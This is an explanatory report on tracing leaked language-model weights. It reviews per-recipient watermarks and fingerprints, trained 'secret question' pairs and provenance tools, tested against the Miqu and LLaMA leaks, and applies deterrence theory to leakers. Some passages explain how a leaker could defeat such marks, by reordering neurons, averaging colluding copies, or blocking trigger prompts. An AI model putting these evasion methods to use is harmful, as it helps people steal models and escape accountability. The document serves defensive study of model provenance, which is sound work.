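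The chance that a given innocent recipient reaches 30, calculated in the same way as for Meta's mark, is about 7 in 10 billion. The chance of at least one false match is 0.007% with 100,000 recipients and would be about 1 in 14 million with 100 customers.

In the scheme's version for many users, each user's copy has a different set of secret shuffles and marked tokens. The developer also adds noise to the unmarked tokens, so that users who compare their copies cannot easily find the marks. Guo and colleagues tried it on Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B, which have roughly 2, 4 and 8 billion weights. With 10 adjusted numbers per token, Llama3-8B averaged 65.59 on ten benchmarks, compared with 65.56 without a mark.

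The mark's detection rate was 100% after 8-bit quantization. It was also 100% at 4 bits, except for Gemma-2B, where it dropped to 84%. The paper does not name the quantization format, and its tests did not go down to the 3 bits of Miqu's smallest file.

In the fine-tuning test, the marked models were trained for five passes over as many as 100,000 examples. In the version for many users, at least 41 of Llama3-8B's 50 tokens still matched, while Gemma-2B's weakest result was 32 matches, just above the threshold. Pruning 10% of the weights hardly affected detection, and pruning more than 30% damaged the models so badly that losing the mark no longer mattered much.

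Guo and colleagues also averaged the copies of up to eight users. With one choice of settings, they could still identify all eight contributors to a Llama3-8B average, but other settings worked only with fewer copies. In an average of eight copies, each user's mark has an eighth of its original strength, which suggests that the mark might also survive averaging with one unmarked related model. But the copies in this test differed only in their marks, whereas two separately fine-tuned models differ in many other ways. The mark is also confined to the embedding table, so whether it survives a merge depends on how the person merging the models handles that table.

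These tests are relevant to identifying a recipient because the developer tries each user's key separately. However, the largest group of colluders was eight, and the error rate for 100,000 recipients is a calculation that assumes the 50 tokens are independent. The claim about reordering and rescaling has less experimental support than the rest. Guo and colleagues justify it with algebra and earlier research on restoring the order of neurons, while their reported experiments cover quantization, fine-tuning, pruning and averaging. The algebra is a good reason to expect the mark to survive reordering and rescaling, but it does not cover a leaker who accepts a small loss of quality and damages the embedding table directly.

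### Thousands of secret questions

A developer can also train a model to give prearranged answers to certain prompts, then read the mark by querying the model as a black box, without access to its weights. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 24,576 pairs of prompts and responses into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Earlier schemes had used up to about 100 pairs.

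It is hard to choose responses that other models seldom give but that do not distort this one. If the prompt asks for the official language of Germany, a random word would be distinctive, but training the model on thousands of random answers would damage it. Nasery and colleagues rank the possible next tokens by probability and set aside the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 80%. They then pick the response at random from the next three. In their example, a model that would normally answer "German" learns to answer "Deutsch". The chosen responses had an average probability of 1.4% before training.

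During training, they also keep the weights close to the original model's and mix in ordinary text. With 1,024 pairs, the model scored 61.1 on a set of six benchmarks, and 77% of the pairs survived fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions. When they paired natural prompts with random responses instead, the score was 55.8 and 8.9% survived. With 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived, leaving the developer nearly 5,000 working pairs.

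To trace a leak, the developer gives each recipient a different selection from one large pool of pairs, choosing at random, separately for each copy, whether to include each pair. Nasery and colleagues included each pair with a probability of 0.243 in their tracing test. With a pool of 2,048 pairs, each copy then contains about 498, and any two copies share about 121.

The developer asks the suspect model all 2,048 questions. Each expected response adds a point to the score of every recipient whose copy contains that question-response pair. The recipient of the leaked copy should score about 498, while every other recipient should score about 121. If only 77% of the responses survived fine-tuning, the scores would be about 383 and 93, still far apart. New recipients can join at any time because their selections do not depend on anyone else's.

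As with the codes in *DeepMarks*, the overlap protects against collusion. Recipients can run their copies side by side and hide any answer on which they disagree, but they cannot recognize the pairs they share by comparing answers. In a test with 2,048 copies and groups of three colluders, the developer identified at least one colluder almost every time once the pool exceeded 2,048 pairs. The test probably simulated the selections and answers, since training 2,048 versions of an 8-billion-weight model would have been very expensive.

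Nasery and colleagues prove that a big enough pool always works against a group of *K* colluders, but their guarantee requires a pool whose size grows with 2^K · K^(K+1). Going from three colluders to five multiplies it by about 770. They expect large groups to be rare because running five models for every question costs five times as much as running one. That argument applies to a company selling access to a model, but somebody who wants to post a file would first have to combine the copies into one model, which the side-by-side test does not cover.

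This scheme therefore has a tested way to identify one recipient among about two thousand. Nasery and colleagues left the combination of fine-tuning and collusion for later research.

### Do the answers survive quantization?

Another group was less impressed by these marks. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, a paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested the scheme with up to 1,024 pairs. They compared it with an older one that uses eight prompts made of random strings, and with a new method of their own. They put each mark into three models, changed the models in various ways and tried to detect the mark five times per change. For Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded this often:

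| Change to the marked model | Eight random prompts | Up to 1,024 natural pairs | Signal spread through French answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantization | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights (Wanda method) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pruning 50% of the weights (Wanda method) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, average of six versions | 40% | 0% | 100% |

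At 4 bits, detection with natural pairs was perfect on Llama-3.2-1B and failed completely on Qwen2.5-3B. Short instructions placed before the user's question also defeated these pairs on the two larger models. That would matter if someone ran a stolen model behind a website, but a developer who has the leaked file can run it without those instructions.

The complete failure after fine-tuning that Gloaguen and colleagues reported is hard to reconcile with the 77% survival that Nasery and colleagues found. Nasery and colleagues counted surviving pairs, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues recorded whether enough pairs survived to pass a threshold, so a result of 0% does not mean that every pair was lost. Gloaguen and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, while Nasery and colleagues started from a base model. Each group was also promoting its own method. A developer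 relying on such pairs would have to repeat the test on their own model with the kinds of fine-tuning they expect.

Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, also describe natural-looking pairs as fragile when somebody trains a model further or merges it. They argue that strange prompts last longer but are easy for the operator of a stolen model to spot and block. They instead fine-tune the model on 100 ordinary news texts and later check whether it assigns those exact texts a suspiciously higher probability than slightly reworded ones. A second model trained on similar texts shows how large a difference to expect by chance. They detected 97% to 100% of the memorized texts in unaltered models. The method needs the model's word probabilities, which anyone with the leaked file can calculate. Xu and colleagues designed it to prove ownership and did not use it to tell recipients apart.

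### A signal spread through many answers

The new method that did so well in the table builds on a known way of marking text and does not depend on any particular answer. Before each token is generated, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and the model slightly favours the green ones. A reader notices nothing, but somebody with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

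A program normally adds this preference while the model runs, so a leaker could leave the program out. Gloaguen and colleagues instead trained the weights to imitate the program, but only for French text. The training also penalized changes to the model's behaviour on other text. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 0.63 to 0.62, and its score on the French one from 0.64 to 0.63.

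The signal lasts because the developer can keep collecting text. If a share *g* of *n* tokens is green, and the expected share without a mark is γ, the strength of the evidence is roughly

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n).

Suppose half the tokens would be green by chance, and fine-tuning has weakened the signal until only 53% are. With 1,000 tokens, z is 1.9, and a score that high or higher happens by chance about 3% of the time. With 100,000 tokens, z is 19, which makes chance an implausible explanation. Gloaguen and colleagues asked 1,000 questions in French and limited each answer to 200 tokens, for a total of up to 200,000 tokens, at a cost they put at about 20 cents.

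They then tried changes aimed at this mark. They fine-tuned the models on French conversations, made them answer French questions in English, and passed the answers through a program built to remove such marks from text. They still detected the mark in every trial. These are strong results for a mark in the answers, but an opponent who knew which language or subject carried it could refuse all questions in that language or on that subject. That defence works for someone running a website but not for someone who has published the file, because the developer can then run the model themselves.

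All these tests were about ownership. A developer could presumably train a different secret key into each recipient's copy and check a leaked model against every key. A z of 19 would be easily high enough to tell thousands of keys apart. But Gloaguen and colleagues did not test this, and their main tests did not include merging. Each recipient's copy would also need its own training run. French would have been an awkward choice for Mistral because its model's French had impressed a French-speaking user.

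### Which marks would have lasted in Miqu

None of these newer methods was available when Mistral sent out its model. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, compared with Miqu's 69 billion. A larger model has more room for a mark, but the results for small models varied enough that a developer should not assume marks would survive at the same rates in a larger one.

The order in which Mistral marked and quantized the model also matters. If Mistral marked a 16-bit copy and the employee then quantized it, the mark had to survive rounding that Mistral did not control. A mark stored in the neuron order would very probably have survived, but it is uncertain whether one based on thousands of natural prompt-and-response pairs would have.

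If Mistral quantized the model first and then wrote the mark into the rounded values, even a simple mark could have survived. Changing a few thousand of 69 billion values by one step would hardly affect the model, and the changes would remain unless someone quantized the file again. They would also survive conversion to 16 bits. But if the employee had received the largest file and made the two smaller ones from it, only the largest would have carried the mark intact, and miqudev posted that one last. EmMark, a 2024 method, marks models that the developer has already quantized. Guo and colleagues, who compare it with their own method, rate it as surviving fine-tuning and further quantization but not reordering.

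Marking a model by neuron order is less convenient after quantization. In a block-wise format, neighbouring weights share a scale, so moving a single neuron can separate some weights from their scale. The developer could move whole blocks of neurons together or, more simply, reorder the neurons in the 16-bit model for each customer and then quantize that copy. Rescaling would be a poor choice for quantized copies. Meta's researchers used multipliers between 0.1 and 10, which can enlarge one weight in a block a hundredfold relative to its neighbour. The shared scale would have to fit the larger weight, so the smaller one would lose most of its precision.

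Whichever order Mistral chose, before sending anything out it could have quantized a marked copy in the common formats and checked that it could still read the mark. Testing its own model would have been more reliable than extrapolating from published tests on other models.

The merges would have been harder to trace than miqudev's own files. The 103-billion-weight version consists of overlapping groups of Miqu's layers, so a mark in neuron order should appear in it, twice where a layer is repeated. But if Mistral had reordered Miqu's neurons, averaging Miqu with another descendant of Llama 2 would have combined unrelated neurons and produced a model that worked badly, and hobbyists would have noticed. If they did get good models by averaging, Miqu's neurons were probably still in Llama 2's order. Hugging Face's count of merges does not show how people made them.

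Nothing suggests that the employee tried to remove a mark, so the relevant tests for Miqu are those of ordinary changes. A developer worried about a more careful leaker could combine a mark in neuron order with one in the answers. Reordering the neurons would erase the first mark but not the one in the answers, and fine-tuning that weakened the mark in the answers would leave most of the one in neuron order.

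### Testing where a model comes from

Many companies that download models instead want to know what a model descends from, because the description on a public site may be false. In 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two models and estimates whether one derives from the other or both share an origin. Cisco's researchers called it a "DNA test for AI models", according to SC Media's *Cisco releases open-source ‘DNA test for AI models’*.

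Cisco's open-source toolkit does not require the developer to put anything into the model beforehand. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* explains that it first compares the models' technical descriptions and, if these do not settle the question, compares the weights in five ways. Two of these look at how the tokens' lists of numbers in the embedding table relate to one another and how large those numbers are. The others compare the small normalization layers, the way the size of the weights varies from layer to layer, and the individual weights in corresponding layers. A new model trained from scratch gives different results on these measures even if its design is the same, whereas fine-tuning changes them little.

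Cisco tested the kit on 55 pairs of related models and 56 pairs of unrelated ones. The kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, including every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized derivative. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. The kit includes a database of about 150 base models, so a user can look for the origin of an unknown file without a candidate in mind.

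With such a tool, outsiders in January 2024 could probably have established quickly that Miqu descended from Llama 2, which they had to infer from indirect clues. They could not have used it to identify Mistral as the source, because Mistral had not published the retrained model and no public database could have contained it. Mistral could not have used it to find out which customer had leaked the file, because all the customers' copies had the same ancestry and the kit tolerates small differences between related models, including those that make up a per-recipient mark.

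Anyone can compare Miqu's individual weights with Llama 2's, since both sets are public, and the comparison could still reveal something about Mistral's watermark. The weights of independently trained models show almost no correlation, and neither should those of two models with the same ancestry if somebody has reordered one model's neurons. A strong correlation throughout the layers would all but rule out a mark like the one Meta's researchers described, but a weak one would be harder to interpret because Mistral's retraining also changed the weights.

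## 2023 to 2026: whether traceability would have deterred the leakers

A mark that survives quantization and fine-tuning can identify the recipient whose copy leaked, but it can prevent the leak only if that recipient knows or suspects the mark exists and fears the consequences of being identified.

### The leaker's calculation

Deterrence theory treats breaking a rule as a choice in which people weigh benefits against costs, as the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) explains. On this theory, a leaker is put off when

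p · F > B.

Here *p* is the leaker's own estimate of the chance of being identified, *F* is the penalty they expect if that happens, and *B* is what they expect to gain. The gain could be money, the admiration of other users, or the satisfaction of giving everyone a model the leaker thinks should be free.

The expected penalty depends on how likely the developer or an employer is to act, and on how much it would hurt if they did. Suppose that a leaker values the leak at 10 points and that a penalty, such as losing a job, would cost them 100. All the numbers in this example are invented:

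| Situation | Leaker's estimate of being identified | Leaker's estimate of a penalty if identified | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark, and the leaker deletes the personal link | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | Leaks |
| Secret mark that the developer can nearly always read | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | Leaks |
| Announced mark | 80% | 50% | 40 | Does not leak |
| Announced mark, but a penalty seems unlikely | 80% | 2% | 1.6 | Leaks |
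| Better announced mark, but a penalty still seems unlikely | 99% | 2% | 2.0 | Leaks |

The secret mark doesn't affect the decision to leak because the leaker doesn't know about it. Improving the announced mark also adds almost no deterrence while the leaker expects to go unpunished. Even a perfect mark would deter this person only if they thought the chance of a penalty was above 10%.

### Certainty, speed and severity

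In the formula, doubling the chance of being identified has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Durlauf and Nagin similarly multiply the chance of apprehension by the length of the sentence in a formal model of crime, then ask how a government should choose between combinations with the same product. A one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison and a one-in-two chance of two years both come to one expected year per offender, so they need about the same number of prison places, but the second takes more police work.

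It is much easier for a developer to raise the chance of identifying a leaker than to raise the penalty. Reordering a large model's neurons to mark a copy takes less than a minute, whereas a lawsuit can take years and may damage the developer's reputation among researchers.

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. According to the National Institute of Justice, even very harsh punishment is ineffective if people think they have only a slim chance of being caught. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. He adds that people's estimates of risk often affect whether they break rules, but not always.

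These findings don't apply directly to model leaks. Someone the police catch usually faces arrest, questioning and perhaps a criminal record, whatever sentence a court later imposes, but a recipient whom a developer identifies may face nothing. Identification would deter leakers in the same way only if it had unpleasant consequences of its own, such as the developer telling the recipient's employer.

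If speed matters as much as Tyler's ranking suggests, cutting off a recipient's access within a day might deter more people than the remote prospect of a lawsuit. This extrapolates from ordinary crime, and the threat of losing access would work only on recipients who wanted the developer's next model.

### What the LLaMA leaker may have been thinking

The person who leaked LLaMA posted anonymously but left a personal download link in the torrent. They may have overlooked it, since it was in a small script in the same folder as the weights. If so, they probably thought they were much harder to identify than they were. A clear warning that every copy was marked might have stopped them, but a secret mark would not have.

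The leaker may instead have known about the link and not cared, or assumed that Meta would do nothing. Meta would then have learned from a mark only what the leaker was already willing to reveal. If the leaker had applied under a false name or used somebody else's link, they would have expected any investigation to lead to the wrong person, and a mark in their copy would have led to the same wrong person.

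The link cannot show which of these is right, but an identifier the leaker could have found by opening a text file did not prevent the leak. Meta could also have warned applicants without marking anything, by telling them in the approval email that it kept a record of who had received each link.

The possible penalty depended partly on who the leaker was. The Verge asked Presser about speculation that a Meta employee had shared the model. In the transcript he published as shawwn, he said he didn't think so, because Meta had been sending links to research engineers and groups it had approved. If he was right, Meta could not have fired the leaker, and the leaker could reasonably have doubted that Meta would go to court or complain to their employer.

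### What the Miqu leaker may have known

The employee who leaked Miqu probably had more to lose. A company can dismiss someone who gives away a supplier's confidential model, and has good reason to if it wants to keep working with that supplier.

Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked, but it is not known whether Mistral had told the customer beforehand. Even if it had, the information may have reached only the managers or lawyers who negotiated the agreement and not the engineers who handled the files. The watermark could not have deterred an employee who did not know about it.

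If the employee did know, they may have believed that quantization would destroy the mark, or decided that the leak was worth the risk. Whoever wrote the introduction to the files described Miqu as the first model in a "potential series", which an employee who expected to be identified within days would be unlikely to write. But the phrase may have been a joke, and the writer may not have been the employee.

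Deterrence depends on people weighing the risk before they act, and Mensch's description of the employee as "over-enthusiastic" suggests that this person may not have done so. A warning at the right moment, such as when the employee opened the folder, might still have helped, but a clause in a contract signed months earlier probably would not have.

A mark can also influence the customer as a company, not only its employees. If Mistral had told each customer that any leaked copy would be traced to that customer, the company would have had a reason to limit access to the files and keep proper logs, even if none of its employees knew about the mark. Meta could expect less of this from many of its recipients, because an individual researcher has no security department.

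### Whether anyone was punished

No penalty for either original leaker seems to be public. Mistral's customer may have privately disciplined or dismissed the employee who leaked Miqu, and Meta may have dealt quietly with the LLaMA recipient. A private penalty could deter colleagues who heard about it, but it would not deter recipients elsewhere.

Mensch's statement may have had some deterrent value. It gave anyone who later received a private Mistral model reason to suspect a watermark, which raised the apparent chance of identification in the formula. But they had also seen the chief executive respond to a leak by jokingly asking for credit, which lowered the apparent penalty.

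One identified insider in the AI industry has faced much more severe punishment. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

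Ding's case involved documents, not weights, and prosecutors accused him of stealing them to benefit Chinese companies. Someone who gives away a model after the developer has shared it with outsiders would be a less obvious target for prosecutors. The case was also slow. Ding began uploading the material in May 2022, the FBI arrested him about 22 months later, and the jury reached its verdict nearly two years after that. Both leakers acted before his arrest, so the case could not have deterred them.

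Ding had uploaded the material to his personal account on Google's own cloud service, but Google found the uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. A mark would likewise help identify a leaker only once the developer had a reason to check for it. A public torrent provides that reason immediately, but a developer may never learn that a recipient has quietly passed marked weights to a competitor.

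### Why a mark does not deter people who repost

Everybody who downloads the first leaker's copy gets that leaker's mark, so reposting it creates no new evidence against the person who reposts it.

In the notes to his download script, under the heading "Will I get in trouble for using this download link?", Presser wrote, "I doubt it." He accepted that knowingly using a private link meant for somebody else might be illegal, but he thought Meta would risk its reputation in machine learning if it pursued people for using a model it advertised as open source.

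Presser also had in mind the precedent of StyleGAN, an image-generating program that Nvidia had released under a similar noncommercial arrangement. The image service Artbreeder used it anyway, and he thought Nvidia had never cared enough to act. But he expected Meta's lawyers to take an interest in anyone who used LLaMA to start a paid service.

Presser was therefore thinking about the chance of being penalized rather than the chance of being identified. He signed the notes with his full name and staked his "personal reputation" on the safety of the script. He also believed that Meta could trace the original leaker, and told The Verge that he would be shocked if it didn't try. He still copied the weights to his own storage, because the evidence pointed to somebody else. A per-recipient mark would have added to the evidence against the original leaker.

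He saw the benefits as large and his own effect on the risks as small. He wanted independent programmers to be able to experiment with the tools professional researchers had, and he pointed out that the torrent "isn't going anywhere". Once a model is public, each person who reposts it can tell themselves that others would do so anyway. His announcement got more than 140,000 views, and he called the response "very gratifying". Publicity was part of the reward, so a threat to identify him would have done little to deter him.

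People reasoned similarly in the Hugging Face discussion of Miqu. The user who asked for the model's removal worried that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from sharing their work. Others promised to upload it again or share it as a torrent. One thought leaks do good, arguing that Llama 2 would not have existed without the LLaMA leak. Another wrote that Mistral did not seem to care, and the company's response gave people little reason to fear a penalty.

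Promises on a discussion page are easy to make, and it is not known how many of these users kept theirs. But all of them could have kept their promises without worrying about a mark. To deter them, a developer would have had to act against the accounts that hosted copies. The worst that such accounts usually faced from Meta's takedown requests was losing the page.

### Announcing the mark or keeping it secret

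The National Institute of Justice notes that police deter crime when they strengthen people's perception that they will be caught. By the same logic, a developer that wants marks to deter leaks has to tell the people who handle the files that their copies are marked, for example through a notice in the download script that they must acknowledge before the download starts.

An announcement also gives a leaker a reason to remove the mark. If the developer says it marks copies by neuron order, anyone with some technical skill can shuffle the neurons. If it says only that a mark exists, the leaker has to guess what kind it is and can never be sure of having removed it. Two recipients who compare their files could find some of the differences, although contacting another recipient about a planned leak is risky.

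A secret mark is more likely to still be in the file after a leak, because the leaker has no particular reason to look for it. But it deters nobody until the developer announces that it has traced a leaker, and after that other recipients know to look for marks.

Developers could get some of both advantages by putting two unrelated marks in each copy and announcing only that copies are marked. A leaker who finds one mark may not look for the other. A mark in the neuron order and one in the model's answers would make a reasonable pair.

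A developer could even claim to have marked each copy without doing so. This would take no technical work and might deter people for a while, but two recipients could expose the bluff by comparing checksums and finding that they matched. LLaMA's recipients probably could have done so within days, since they very likely all had the same files. They would then have had less reason to believe later warnings.

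How much an announcement achieves also depends on the number of recipients, because a single leak is enough to make the weights public. Suppose that each recipient independently has a 1-in-200 chance of leaking the model, another invented number. The chance of at least one leak is then:

| Effect of the announcement | 10 customers | 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind | 4.9% | 99.3% |
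| Half of the would-be leakers give up | 2.5% | 91.8% |
| Nine in ten give up | 0.5% | 39.4% |

Deterring half of the would-be leakers halves the risk of a leak among ten customers but hardly changes it among a thousand researchers, because at least one of the remaining would-be leakers is still very likely to leak the model. To make a leak unlikely in the larger group, the announcement would have to deter nearly all of them.

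This is an argument for announcing marks to a small group of customers, as Mistral could have done. The case is less clear for a release as broad as LLaMA's. A warning would have taken little effort and might have stopped a careless leaker, but Meta should still have expected a leak, and a secret mark would have given it a better chance of tracing it. The calculation also treats recipients as independent. The risk is higher if one unpunished leak encourages others, and lower if a well-publicised penalty frightens everybody at once.

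### Leaks after Miqu

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, reportedly leaked in late July 2024, the day before its official release. On release day, the GenAI360 newsletter's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* said that somebody had "allegedly" leaked it on Hugging Face and that people could download it through 4chan.

NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* says that a user reported the leak in the early morning of 23 July and that the files totaled about 764 gigabytes. That is close to the 810 gigabytes that 405 billion weights need at 16 bits, so the files were probably not quantized. A Hugging Face repository had appeared earlier and then vanished, apparently because its owner had not made it private in time. Neither source is strong, and neither identifies the repository's owner.

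If that explanation is correct, the leak began with an accident, and fear of identification prevents accidents only by making people more careful. The repository's account name would also have been a quicker clue than a mark in the weights. The people who then spread the files on 4chan may have acted deliberately, but a mark would have pointed to the repository's owner, not to them.

The stakes were lower than in the earlier cases because Meta was about to publish the model anyway. The leak gave people a head start of about a day. Meta would have had little reason to pursue anyone over that, and a potential leaker could have predicted this. A mark is more likely to deter a leak of pre-release weights when the developer intends to keep the final model private.

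Unauthorized people can also use a restricted model without obtaining its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic believed could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced that it would release the model to a limited number of companies for testing, and had used it regularly since.

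Bloomberg described people using Mythos and did not report a leak of its weights. When a model stays on servers the developer controls, a mark in the weights cannot show who is using it. The developer needs to know which login or key the intruders are using so it can cut off their access. Meta and Mistral could not cut off access once people had downloaded their files.

### Whether developers now mark partners' copies

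Outsiders cannot easily tell how common marking has become. A developer that relies on secret marks has a good reason not to mention them, so its silence does not show that its partners' copies are identical. Meta's researchers described a marking method in 2023, and Liu and colleagues were still proposing ways to mark each licensee's copy in 2026, but neither paper establishes whether any developer marks the models it shares.

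Mensch's remark about Miqu is a rare case of a developer saying publicly that a privately shared model carried a watermark, though he did not say whether each customer's watermark was different. Partners could learn more than outsiders by comparing the checksums of their copies. But different checksums would not prove that the developer had marked the weights, because changing a file's description also changes its checksum. The partners would then have to compare the weights themselves, which their agreements with the developer might forbid.
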